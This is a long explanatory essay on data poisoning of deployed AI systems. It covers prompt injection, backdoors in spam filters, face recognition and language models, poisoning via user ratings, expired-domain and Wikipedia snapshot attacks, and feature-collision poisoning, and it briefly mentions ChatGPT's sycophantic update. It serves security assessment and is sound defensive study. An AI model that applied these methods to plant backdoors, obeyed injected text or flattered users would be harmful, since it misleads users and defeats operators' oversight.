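# How much an attacker must know to poison a deployed AI system

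## Deployed AI systems, data poisoning and what an attacker can know

Data poisoning means adding or altering data that an AI system will later train on or look up, so that the system behaves as the attacker wants. An attacker can do this without breaking into anything, for example by publishing a web page, uploading a picture or submitting a rating, if the system's operators collect that data and feed it in.

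Data poisoning is older than today's language models. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. In 2008, researchers attacked spam filters by composing spam that contained long runs of words from ordinary mail. A filter trained on these messages learned to treat the words as signs of spam and then blocked legitimate mail. In both cases, the researchers assumed an attacker who knew the training algorithm, the training data, the finished model and its features, which are the measurable properties of an input that a model works from, such as the words in a message. An outsider facing a company's live system seldom knows that much. How much the outsider needs to know affects how exposed the system is, and it varies with the kind of poisoning and the part of the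 system that the poison has to reach.

Poisoning attacks have different aims. Availability poisoning makes a model worse overall, and operators usually notice it because the standard accuracy figures drop. Targeted poisoning changes the output only for a few chosen inputs. A backdoor is behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. In the first such backdoor attack, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, and the classifier then put images with the patch into the class the researchers had picked. Average accuracy gives little warning of a backdoor. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) that large networks can memorise odd examples with little loss of accuracy on ordinary ones, so the planted behaviour can lie dormant until someone presents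 the trigger.

The crudest form of poisoning uses wrong labels, such as a picture of a dog labeled "cat". But attackers often cannot choose the labels. When someone submits a program to a malware database, antivirus engines or the engineers who maintain the detector label it as harmful or harmless. Clean-label poisoning uses examples whose labels look correct to a human checker. According to NIST, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples, but the assumptions about the attacker are more realistic.

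### Evasion and prompt injection

Two other attacks, evasion and backdoors, resemble poisoning, but defences against one of the three do not automatically cover the others. In evasion, the attacker slightly changes an input, such as a photograph or a file, so that a finished model misjudges it. Evasion therefore works only on inputs that the attacker controls. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) describes an app developer who wants a malware detector to block a competitor's harmless app. The developer cannot use evasion, because they cannot edit the competitor's app, but they may be able to slip examples into the detector's training set and so move the boundary it draws between harmful and harmless programs. A backdoor attack combines poisoning and evasion, since the attacker must first poison the training data and later put the backdoor's trigger into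 an input.

Prompt injection is text that a language model treats as an instruction, against the intentions of whoever set up the system. It works because developers pass instructions and data to the model through the same channel, without reliably marking which is which. A user can type the text directly. In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides it in a web page or email that the system will read.

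Indirect prompt injection and the poisoning of looked-up documents reach a system by the same route but differ in content. A forum post that states a false refund period poisons the system's sources, while one that orders the system to disregard its rules is a prompt injection. Many planted texts could do both. NIST uses "poisoning" mostly for the training stage and classes the planting of documents in a searchable knowledge base as indirect prompt injection. Zhao and colleagues likewise define data poisoning by the training set. The wider usage, which covers both lookup and training, suits someone assessing a whole system, because the same forum post may enter the search index today and the training set next month, and its author needs a forum account in either case.

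### Where outside data enters a system

Suppose a company sells home routers and runs a support assistant on its website. A customer uploads a photograph of a router with a red light and asks what to do. The photograph goes to an encoder, which turns images or text into lists of numbers (embeddings) that other components can use. A retriever then searches the company's help pages and a public user forum for a few passages that seem relevant to the question. A language model receives the question, the embedding and the passages, and writes an answer. The customer may click a thumbs-up button, and the company occasionally retrains the language model on those ratings.

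The encoder, the retriever and the language model are components, meaning separately built parts of one deployed system. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers from documents that a retriever has fetched. Different organisations often build the different components. NIST observes that in generative AI one group may collect the data, another may train the model, and others may host it and write the application around it. An attacker may therefore know a lot about one component, because its maker has published everything about it, and nothing about another.

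Outside data can enter such a chain in four places, and researchers have studied training data the longest. Developers of large models collect text and images from more public sources than anyone could check by hand. Some dataset publishers distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content itself, so an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and put different content there before the next developer downloads it. For the support assistant, the makers of the encoder and the language model gathered most of the training data before the company was involved.

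The second way to poison the system is through the documents it retrieves. This poison can take effect without a training run, once the document is in the index and the retriever selects it for a customer's question. The support assistant retrieves from the help pages, which only staff can edit, and from the forum, where anyone with an account can post.

User feedback is the third, and large companies do train on it. An update on 25 April 2025 made ChatGPT sycophantic, or too ready to flatter and agree. OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem, and it believed that together they had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025). The episode is weak evidence about poisoning because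 OpenAI was describing a training mistake, not an attack, but it does show that ordinary users' ratings reached the training of a very widely used model.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a malicious user could exploit training on user ratings, using two open models with seven billion parameters each. The attacker chooses the question and the rating, but the model writes the answer. The attacker words the question so that the model sometimes produces a false statement and sometimes a true one, then rewards the false one whenever it appears. When the operator next trains the model on the accumulated ratings, these rewards make the false statement more likely. The attacker hopes the model will also repeat it when other people ask about the subject in their own words.

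The fourth entrance is stored memory, the notes that some systems save in one session and consult in later ones. In March 2025 NIST mentioned memory as a feature that agents (programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions) may have, and described security research on agents as still in its early stages. The support assistant keeps no notes. If the company added them, the risk would depend largely on whether one customer's notes could affect another customer's answers. If they could not, an attacker who planted a false note through an ordinary conversation would mainly make the assistant's answers to themselves worse.

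### White-box, grey-box and black-box

Security researchers usually classify attacks by what the attacker knows about the inside of the model. Under NIST's definitions, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the model's architecture and the training settings. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system but may be able to send the model inputs and see its outputs. A grey-box attacker is anywhere in between, and might know the architecture but not the parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training, or the parameters but not the training data.

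These labels are much less exact than they look. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) analysed what they called black-box attacks. Their attacker does not know the training data or the type of classifier and cannot query the classifier, but does know the features, which for images they take to be the pixels. The attacker gathers a dataset, ideally one that resembles the real training data, and uses it to train a surrogate, which is a model built or borrowed to stand in for the one under attack. The attacker then designs the poison against the surrogate and relies on transfer, meaning that the poison also works against the real model.

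NIST lists knowledge of the features and access to similarly distributed data as common grey-box assumptions, and it cites this study when it describes grey-box poisoning. NIST therefore treats the attack as grey-box, although the researchers who devised it call it black-box.

Suciu and colleagues had found a similar inconsistency in earlier work. The black-box attacker in one study knew the full feature representation, while the one in another study had access only to the raw data. The difference is large in malware detection, where the raw data is the program file. The features might include the system calls that the program makes, which an outsider can work out, and a reputation score that the vendor computes and never discloses. An attacker with only the file does not know which of its properties the detector uses. The three labels work even less well for commercial detectors because,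 as Suciu and colleagues note, a vendor may combine a publicly known architecture with private data and a mixture of known and secret features. An attack on such a product is correctly called "grey-box", but the label gives a defender almost no information.

Hillel and colleagues use "black-box" in yet another sense, to mean that the attacker cannot dictate the text of the model's answers. This limits what the attacker can do rather than what the attacker knows, but a person who reads only the label could easily confuse the two.

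### Query access and leverage

Query access is the ability to send inputs to a running system and see its outputs. Leverage is the part of the system's data that the attacker can change. NIST lists query access, control over training data and control over the documents that a model reads at run time as separate capabilities, and an attacker can have one without another. Suppose the router company lets anybody chat with the assistant but retrains only on ratings from customers with a verified purchase. A stranger then has unlimited query access but no leverage through feedback. If the assistant is instead open only to customers who log in with a serial number, while the forum is open to everyone, a stranger can plant as many posts as the moderators allow but can't see the assistant's answers.

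An outsider who can query a system may be able to identify which known component it uses from its outputs (fingerprinting), or reconstruct a model's parameters, structure or behaviour from its answers (model extraction). NIST describes model extraction as often a step towards other attacks, since an attacker who has learned the weights and architecture can then use stronger white-box or grey-box methods. Queries also let an attacker check whether a planted document has surfaced in the answers. Querying does not alter the system's data, and restricting queries does not stop an attacker from posting on a company's forum.

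A comparison in Hillel and colleagues' experiments shows how much leverage matters by itself. They first wrote poisoned examples, including the false answers, straight into the training set, as an insider could. In a separate run, the attacker supplied only questions and ratings. Both runs used 2,000 training examples, a tenth of them poisoned, and neither attack used the model's parameters. The researchers then measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack has its intended effect, which here was to make the model affirm an invented fact about a creature that does not exist.

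When the attacker wrote the answers directly, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials and stated it in answer to 93% of open questions. When the attacker could only rate answers, the model chose the falsehood in 51% of multiple-choice trials, up from 5% before the attack, or in 65% if the attacker also attached the target question to the prompt. But when asked open questions about the invented creature, it answered as it had before the poisoning. Even in a preliminary run where 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it gave poisoned answers to only 16% of open questions. The attacker knew nothing about the model's internals in any of these tests. Losing control over the answer text removed most of the effect on open questions, the setting that resembles real use.

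Insecure code was the exception. With the original 2,000 examples, ratings alone got the model to write a known security flaw into 60% of its solutions to open coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to overturn something it knows. That seems plausible, though they tested only a few cases of each kind.

### Two ways to write the assumptions down

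Since the three labels leave so much out, researchers have proposed notations that force an author to state each assumption. Demontis and colleagues write the attacker's knowledge as a tuple, that is, an ordered list with a fixed number of places:

$$\kappa = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, \mathbf{w})$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, $\mathcal{X}$ the set of features, $f$ the learning algorithm together with the objective that it minimises in training, and $\mathbf{w}$ the parameters that result. A white-box attacker has all four. A hat over a symbol marks something that the attacker has only in an approximate version, so the black-box attacker of their study becomes

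$$\hat{\kappa} = (\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, \hat{f}, \hat{\mathbf{w}})$$

The missing hat on $\mathcal{X}$ means that the attacker is assumed to know it, which the word "black-box" concealed. The tuple records only what the attacker knows. Demontis and colleagues separately describe what the attacker may change, as a set $\Phi(\mathbf{x})$ of permitted modifications to a starting example $\mathbf{x}$. A malware author, for instance, may only make changes that leave the program working.

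Suciu and colleagues combined an attacker's knowledge and control in a single scheme with four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL. They then tested their own poisoning attack under weaker and weaker assumptions. NIST still cited the scheme in 2025 as the framework for classifying grey-box attacks. The dimensions are as follows.

- Features: the subset of features that the attacker can read. An attacker who lacks some of them works with an approximation of the real model.
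- Algorithm: the learning algorithm that the attacker uses to craft the poison. If it differs from the victim's, the attacker has to hope for transfer.
- Instances: the labelled training examples available to the attacker. With a partial or different set, the attacker may exploit gaps that do not exist in the victim's data, and so overestimate the effect of the poison.
- Leverage: the subset of features that the attacker can modify. It puts an upper bound on how far poisoned examples can shift the model, and features outside the attacker's reach can cancel out the ones that he or she has changed.

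Leverage has a narrower meaning in FAIL than in discussions of whole systems, because Suciu and colleagues were considering a single classifier whose input is a list of features. The idea extends to whole systems with little difficulty. Instances in FAIL correspond to $\mathcal{D}$ in the tuple, features to $\mathcal{X}$, and algorithm to $f$ and $\mathbf{w}$ together. Leverage corresponds only to $\Phi(\mathbf{x})$, a set separate from the tuple.

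Suciu and colleagues pose questions for each dimension: which features could the operator keep secret, does the attacker know the class of algorithm, are the known examples sufficient to train a decent classifier, and which features can the attacker modify and with what side effects? For the support assistant, the answers depend on the outsider. The table compares someone who writes on the forum with someone who chats with the assistant and rates its answers, assuming that the company has published nothing about how the assistant works.

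| Dimension | Forum poster | Rater |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Sees the text of every post. Does not see the embeddings, or any hidden ranking signal such as a trust score for each author. | Sees the question, the answer and his or her own rating. Does not see any score that the company uses to filter ratings. |
| Algorithm | Has to guess the retriever and the encoder behind it. | Has to guess the language model and the method of retraining. |
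| Instances | Can read the forum and the help pages, and so nearly everything that the retriever searches. | Has only his or her own conversations. Other customers' ratings are private. |
| Leverage | Controls the wording of his or her own posts, but not the help pages or other people's posts. | Controls the question and the rating, but not the answer text or the selection of ratings for training. |

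The forum poster is unusual by the standards of the older literature, knowing almost everything about the instances and very little about the algorithm. The attack can also have side effects. In an example from Suciu and colleagues, an attacker who injects tweets to change how often certain words occur also changes every feature that depends on the number of tweets. A poster who floods the forum likewise raises the count of new posts, which the moderators may well be watching.

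The effect of a rater's attack can depend a good deal on the company's retraining method, which the rater can't see from the chat window. The multiple-choice figures of 51% and 65% came from KTO, which learns from single positive or negative ratings. When Hillel and colleagues switched to DPO, which learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, they reported an effect of about 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open questions. They call the results comparable, and the direction is the same, but the effect is smaller than a rater would expect from the KTO figures.

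The image encoder needs its own entry. A customer who uploads a doctored photograph has complete control over its pixels, but if the company never trains on customers' photographs, the customer has no leverage over the encoder and can at most use the photograph to attempt evasion. If the company keeps the photographs and its staff label them for a later training run, the customer has leverage over pixels but not over labels, which is the clean-label situation. Someone else may have had leverage years earlier by publishing pictures that the encoder's makers collected from the web. An assessor therefore has to fill in the four dimensions separately for each component and each kind of outsider, because a single label for the whole assistant would combine cases that have little in common.

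Neither notation has a place for query access. Demontis and colleagues state in their text that their black-box attacker has none, and Suciu and colleagues treat the number of queries as a budget limit for evasion. Anyone who applies either notation to a deployed system has to add query access, because only a forum poster who can also question the assistant can test guesses about its retriever.

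## Poisoning that requires no knowledge of the model

Someone who posts on the router company's forum has to guess which retriever and encoder the support assistant uses. For some attacks a wrong guess does not matter, because the same poisoned data would work on almost any model. An assessor should first ask whether the attack depends on the model at all. If it does not, keeping the model secret gives no protection, and the assessor can move on to who can place data in the system and how much they can place.

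The main example is a backdoor that relies on a repeated association. The attacker adds the same trigger to a number of training examples, pairs each with the same outcome, and waits for the operator to train a model on them.

### Why almost any model learns the association

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the ones in the training examples. With poisoned examples in the mix, the total loss is

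$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i \in \text{clean}} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \sum_{j \in \text{poisoned}} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tau(x_j)),\, y^t\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $\ell$ is the loss on one example, $\tau$ is the operation that adds the trigger and $y^t$ is the outcome the attacker wants. Every example in the second sum has the trigger and the same outcome. A model can bring that sum close to zero by learning one rule, which is to produce $y^t$ whenever the trigger is present. The rule adds almost nothing to the first sum, because ordinary examples do not contain the trigger.

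The attacker has to choose $\tau$ and $y^t$ but can do so without knowing anything about $f$ or $\theta$, so the attack requires neither the model's architecture nor its gradients (calculations of how a small change would raise or lower the loss). The attack can still fail if the model is too simple to represent the rule, if the operator's processing removes the trigger before training, or if the trigger is so common in ordinary data that the clean examples contradict the rule. By contrast, an attacker who cannot use wrong labels and wants the model to misjudge an input that contains no trigger often has to calculate the poison on a surrogate model.

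### Spam filters

A word-based spam filter estimates how likely a message is to be spam from how often its words have appeared in spam and in ordinary mail. In 2004 John Graham-Cumming padded spam with extra words to find which ones helped a message get past one particular filter as it was configured. This was an evasion attack, and the words he found were specific to that filter.

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on the training data of the SpamBayes spam filter. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless. Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, described the method as loading spam with huge dictionaries. The researchers assumed that the attacker had full knowledge, but this dictionary attack uses hardly any of it. The attacker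 has to know that the filter scores words, that it learns from incoming mail, and which language the victim writes in.

Nelson and colleagues also demonstrated focused attacks, which stop a victim from receiving a specific email. The attacker fills the spam with words that the email is likely to contain, such as the product names and phrases in a supplier's quotation. This requires some knowledge of the email but no more knowledge of the filter. It lets the attacker block one chosen message, which the victim is less likely to notice than the loss of half the inbox.

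### Face recognition

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) tried to plant backdoors with no knowledge of the model's architecture, parameters or training data. They imagined a face-recognition system that unlocks office doors, and wanted it to identify anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as a chosen employee. They trained the DeepID network on video frames of 1,283 people and made the poisoned examples from a separate portion of the same collection, so the simulated attacker never saw the training images.

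In the simplest attack, the trigger was one photograph of a face. The researchers added five slightly noisy copies of it to the training set under another person's name. In all ten repeats, the network then identified every new noisy copy as that person. Its accuracy on ordinary faces stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, against 97.83% for an unpoisoned network, so the usual accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

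A pattern that has to work on many different faces takes more examples. To hide the pattern from human checkers, the researchers blended it into the photographs:

$$x' = \alpha \cdot k + (1-\alpha) \cdot x$$

Here $x$ is an ordinary face, $k$ is the pattern and $\alpha$ is its strength. The attacker can use a faint pattern in the training images and a strong one later, in front of the camera. Making the poisoned images does not involve the model. According to Chen and colleagues, the attack works because large networks can fit their training data very closely and generalise to the later triggered inputs, which resemble the poisoned examples.

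The attack's success depended heavily on the trigger. With purple sunglasses blended in at a strength of 0.2, 57 poisoned images gave a success rate above 90%. The same number gave 7.25% with large black-framed glasses, which generally needed about ten times as many images to match the sunglasses. The researchers suggest that sunglasses are easier for a network to associate with a name because they cover more of the face.

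They repeated the attacks on a second network, VGG-Face, whose makers had already trained all its layers on clean faces. Only the last layer learned from the poisoned data.

| Trigger | DeepID | VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Faint cartoon image | 230 poisoned images, 95.7% success | 1,154 poisoned images, 92.7% success |
| Random-noise pattern | 115 poisoned images, 97.4% success | 11 poisoned images, 99.9% success |
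| Purple sunglasses, unblended | 57 poisoned images, about 90% success | 230 poisoned images, 93.1% success |

Changing the network multiplied the number of images needed for the cartoon by about five and reduced the number needed for the noise pattern, although the reduction may be smaller than it appears because the published DeepID results for that pattern start at 115 images. An attacker who knew nothing about the network could not have predicted either change. In these tests, ignorance of the model made the attack harder to plan and sometimes meant that it needed more images, but every trigger in the table worked on both networks given enough images. The attacker did need to be able to add photographs under false names, and Chen and colleagues imagined an insider, or an intruder in the data-collection team, who could do so.

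### 250 documents in a language model's training data

Research on language models long measured poison as a percentage of the training data. By that measure large models look fairly safe, because an attacker who needs 0.1% of the data would have to supply 260 million poisoned tokens (words or pieces of words) for a model that trains on 260 billion. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough instead. The team came mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

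The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each training set and ran every combination three times.

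Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a short trigger keyword and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after the keyword and behave normally otherwise. Only the list of tokens used for the gibberish had any link to a model, and the researchers took it from a published tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Another list would probably work as well, since the text is random. Anthropic suggests that someone might put such a keyword on certain web pages to make models unusable when they retrieve those pages.

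The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it before a model had learned to follow instructions. They compared the perplexity of each model's continuations of 300 test passages with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when a text consists of improbable tokens, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents but succeeded at every size with 250, when perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained roughly 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. In Anthropic's chart for 250 documents, the smallest model was the last to produce gibberish, and its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with around 400 or more for the others. With 500 documents, the curves for the four sizes largely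 overlapped.

Extra clean text probably diluted the poison so little for two reasons. Ordinary documents almost never contain the keyword, so training on a billion more of them does little to undo the rule the model learned. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, as Souly and colleagues note, which may offset whatever dilution there is.

To test whether the result held for a less crude behaviour, the researchers resumed the half-finished training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. But the attack needed more of them in total when many fell into the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. The researchers think a model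 may need a certain number of separate adjustments on poisoned data, but they leave the question to further work.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that turns a general model into an assistant. They planted a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that made the model answer harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

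Their tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo come closest to an attack on an unknown model, because they could only send data to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose workings OpenAI does not publish. The language-switching backdoor passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. But the number needed also depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how strongly each batch changes the model. At the highest rate they tried, 20 poisoned examples were enough to pass 80%, and at the lowest they needed 90. As with the face-recognition networks, an outsider can't see a setting that changes the number of poisoned examples needed several times over, and would have to plant many extra.

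### Limits of the result

The experiments support the claim that poisoning can disrupt models of different sizes, up to 13 billion parameters, when they are trained from scratch. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend continues in larger models. TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* describes the result more broadly, saying the corrupted data can disrupt models "regardless of their size". Two of the researchers, Davies and Gal (2025), also wrote "regardless of model size or training data volume" in their announcement, which has the same title as the paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

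Further training weakened the backdoors, so the experiments do not show that 250 documents corrupt a model permanently. When Souly and colleagues continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. They then fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers, to simulate the stage of training that teaches a model to refuse bad requests. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples were enough to bring the backdoor's success rate below 30%, and in Pythia the rate fell almost to zero. This test somewhat favours the defender, because the new examples targeted the behaviour the backdoor produced, and an operator unaware of a backdoor cannot do this deliberately.

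The researchers did not put their models through a realistic version of the training that commercial assistants receive, and they call the earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive further training inconclusive. By their account, Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors that make a model output gibberish survived, but those that make it give harmful answers mostly did not. Hubinger and colleagues found the same year that backdoors persisted more in larger models, though they had planted theirs after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

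The difficulty of poisoning a model also depends on the behaviour the attacker wants. The 250-document figure is for gibberish, which is a nuisance and easy to spot. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant insecure code or bypass safety training, and leaves open whether the number of documents stays constant for those behaviours. The backdoor for harmful requests worked in fine-tuning, but the attacker in that test wrote both the requests and the answers. Hillel and colleagues' raters, who could not write the answers, had far less success in changing how a model answered open questions.

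### Knowing how the operator collects data

Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, but an outsider has to get them included. Anthropic considers this the attacker's main difficulty, and says that anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. So the attacker has to find out which sources the operator collects, when it collects them and what it filters out, rather than study the model.

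*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an outsider could learn the exact sources and timing of data collection for some large datasets. When an image dataset is published as a list of web addresses with captions, an attacker can use the list to find expired domains to buy. The timing then hardly matters, because every later download fetches the attacker's content. At 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million, cost $60 or less a year. When COYO-700M, another such list, was released in August 2022, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that were for sale for under $1,000 in total.

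To find out whether people still download the old lists, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets, served no images from them and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already carried out the attack, and found none.

An attacker who buys domains controls the images but not the captions, which are fixed in the list, so the attacker chooses addresses whose captions already contain the right words. Carlini and colleagues simulated the attack on a private copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image-and-text model on the result. The model put a chosen picture into the target class in 60% of cases. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as obscene succeeded more than 90% of the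 time.

Wikipedia presented a different problem, because volunteers usually revert vandalism quickly. But developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and a bad edit that is live at the moment of the snapshot stays in it for good. The snapshot program worked through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so an attacker could predict when it would reach a given article from its timing on the previous occasion:

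$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

Here $t_i$ is when the program copies article $i$, $t_0$ is the snapshot's start time, which Wikimedia published, and "prev" marks the same times for the previous snapshot. Most predictions fell within about 30 minutes of the researchers' best reconstruction of the copying time. Since about a third of reversions took longer than an hour, the researchers estimated that an attacker could get bad edits into 6.5% of English articles. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%. They made no edits themselves, and they concede that bans and rate limits on editing would prevent an attack on this scale.

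Given the later finding about absolute numbers, an attacker may not need that scale. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.5% of Wikipedia would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a large public training set. This is well over a thousand times the share that 250 documents took up in their largest runs. If a similarly small number of documents is enough when the text comes from Wikipedia, an attacker who makes a few hundred well-timed edits would be a more realistic threat than one who vandalises hundreds of thousands of articles.

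Some operators have since fixed the first of these weaknesses. The revised version of Carlini and colleagues' paper reports that six of the datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if any byte of an image changes, and that the most popular download tool can check them. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared came without hashes. The check also rejects images that a site has merely resized or recompressed. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day so that it could include trusted editors' corrections. Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness. General crawls of the web are harder to protect because nobody has a trusted original to compare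 them with.

Filtering is the hardest part for an outsider to observe, and an attacker who guesses wrong about it may lose every planted document without finding out. The documents that Souly and colleagues used end in hundreds of random tokens, and a filter that discards improbable text might well remove them. Poison that resembles ordinary data is more likely to get through. Chen and colleagues tested two of their strongest attacks against a filter that removed the 5% of training images furthest from the average, and it caught none of the poisoned images.

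For the support assistant, the important facts are therefore whether the company trains on forum posts, how often it does so, and whether moderators or software screen the posts first. A poster who knows this can attempt a backdoor without knowing which language model the company uses. AI developers differ widely in how much of this information they disclose.

### Choosing which examples to poison

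An attacker who has the whole training set can improve on random placement without knowing the model. In *Diversity Matters*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker has a published image dataset and can alter and relabel a very small part of it before the victim trains. The attacker knows nothing about the victim's architecture, parameters or training procedure, but has a publicly available encoder.

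The attacker first runs every image outside the target class through the encoder to get its embedding, then groups the embeddings into as many clusters as there are images to poison. The attacker then picks the image closest to the centre of each cluster, adds the trigger and changes the label. This makes the poisoned images represent the whole dataset and avoids poisoning near-duplicates.

Yang and colleagues poisoned 20 images, or 0.04% of the training set, in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. With a small patch as the trigger, the attack succeeded 81.2% of the time on average when they chose the images at random and 98.3% when they used their selection method. Across six combinations of dataset and trigger, random choice averaged 83.4% and their method 96.3%, with gains of about 5 to 28 percentage points in individual combinations. A variant that also tried to cover the most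 unusual images did worse than random choice, succeeding only about 51% of the time on CIFAR-10.

The encoder did not have to match the victim's model. In the CIFAR-10 test with the patch, five different public encoders gave success rates between 95.5% and 98.3%. The victim's design mattered somewhat more. Success rates were between 97.4% and 99.2% on three networks of one common type, and 89.7% on a network of another type. Changing the optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters, lowered the rate to between 86.3% and 91.8%.

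The gain over random choice is modest, because random choice already succeeded in most attempts, and an attacker who could poison a few dozen more images might not need it. The attacker in these tests also has a complete copy of the training data and the power to change its labels, which few outsiders have. Someone who posts on a forum or buys an expired domain can poison only the examples they can reach.

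## Poisoning designed on a copy of the model, and the cost of a wrong guess

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to misjudge one particular photograph but can neither put a trigger in it nor use wrong labels. Repeating an association in the training data does not help here. The attacker has to work out how each poisoned image will change the trained model, and an outsider has to do that on a surrogate, a model that stands in for the real one.

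A wrong guess about the real model can lower an attack's success rate slightly or almost to zero. In one set of experiments, guessing the wrong network architecture lowered it by three to five percentage points. In another, not knowing most of a malware detector's features lowered it from 50% to 3%.

### An optimisation inside an optimisation

The attacker has to choose the poison before training but judges it by how the model behaves afterwards. This gives a problem with two levels:

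$$\min_{P \in \Phi} \; A\big(\mathbf{w}^\star(P)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbf{w}^\star(P) \in \arg\min_{\mathbf{w}} \; \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D} \cup P,\ \mathbf{w})$$

$P$ is the set of poisoned examples, and $\Phi$ is the collection of sets the attacker could produce, for instance sets of photographs with changes too slight for a person to notice. $\mathcal{D}$ is the clean training data, and $\mathcal{D} \cup P$ adds the poison to it. The part after "subject to" is the victim's ordinary training, with parameters $\mathbf{w}$ and training loss $\mathcal{L}$. Its result, $\mathbf{w}^\star(P)$, depends on the poison.

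$A$ is the attacker's loss, which is low when the trained model does what the attacker wants. In a targeted attack, it could be the model's loss on the target photograph, calculated as if the attacker's preferred label were the right one. Demontis and colleagues, who studied availability poisoning, maximise the model's error on clean data in the outer level, which is the same problem with the sign reversed.

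To improve a poisoned example $\mathbf{x}$ step by step, the attacker needs to know how a small change to it would alter $A$. The example affects $A$ only through training, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} A = \Big(\frac{\partial \mathbf{w}^\star}{\partial \mathbf{x}}\Big)^{\top} \nabla_{\mathbf{w}} A$$

The second factor describes how the attacker's loss responds to the parameters, and is easy to compute. The first describes how the trained parameters would change if the attacker slightly altered the example and the victim retrained from scratch. For simple models such as logistic regression, the attacker can derive it from the fact that the gradient of the training loss is zero when training has finished. *MetaPoison* (2020) describes the exact problem as intractable for deep neural networks, because they are complex and need large datasets. Classical methods had failed on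 them, which led one group in 2017 to conclude that neural networks were harder to poison than other learning algorithms.

The victim holds the training data, the training loss and the architecture that determines what $\mathbf{w}$ can be, so an outsider must use a substitute for each.

### Feature collision

In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) found a way to avoid the inner problem. Many developers take a public encoder, freeze its parameters and train only a small final layer on their own data. Because the encoder stays fixed, the attacker does not have to predict how training will change it. Shafahi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the encoder and its parameters but not the training data.

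Imagine that the router company builds a classifier on a frozen public encoder to sort customers' photographs into "working" and "faulty", and that its staff label the training photographs. An attacker wants a certain photograph of a faulty router to come out as "working". The attacker starts from a photograph of a working router and alters it slightly, until its embedding almost coincides with that of the faulty one:

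$$p = \arg\min_{x} \; \|g(x) - g(t)\|^2 + \beta\, \|x - b\|^2$$

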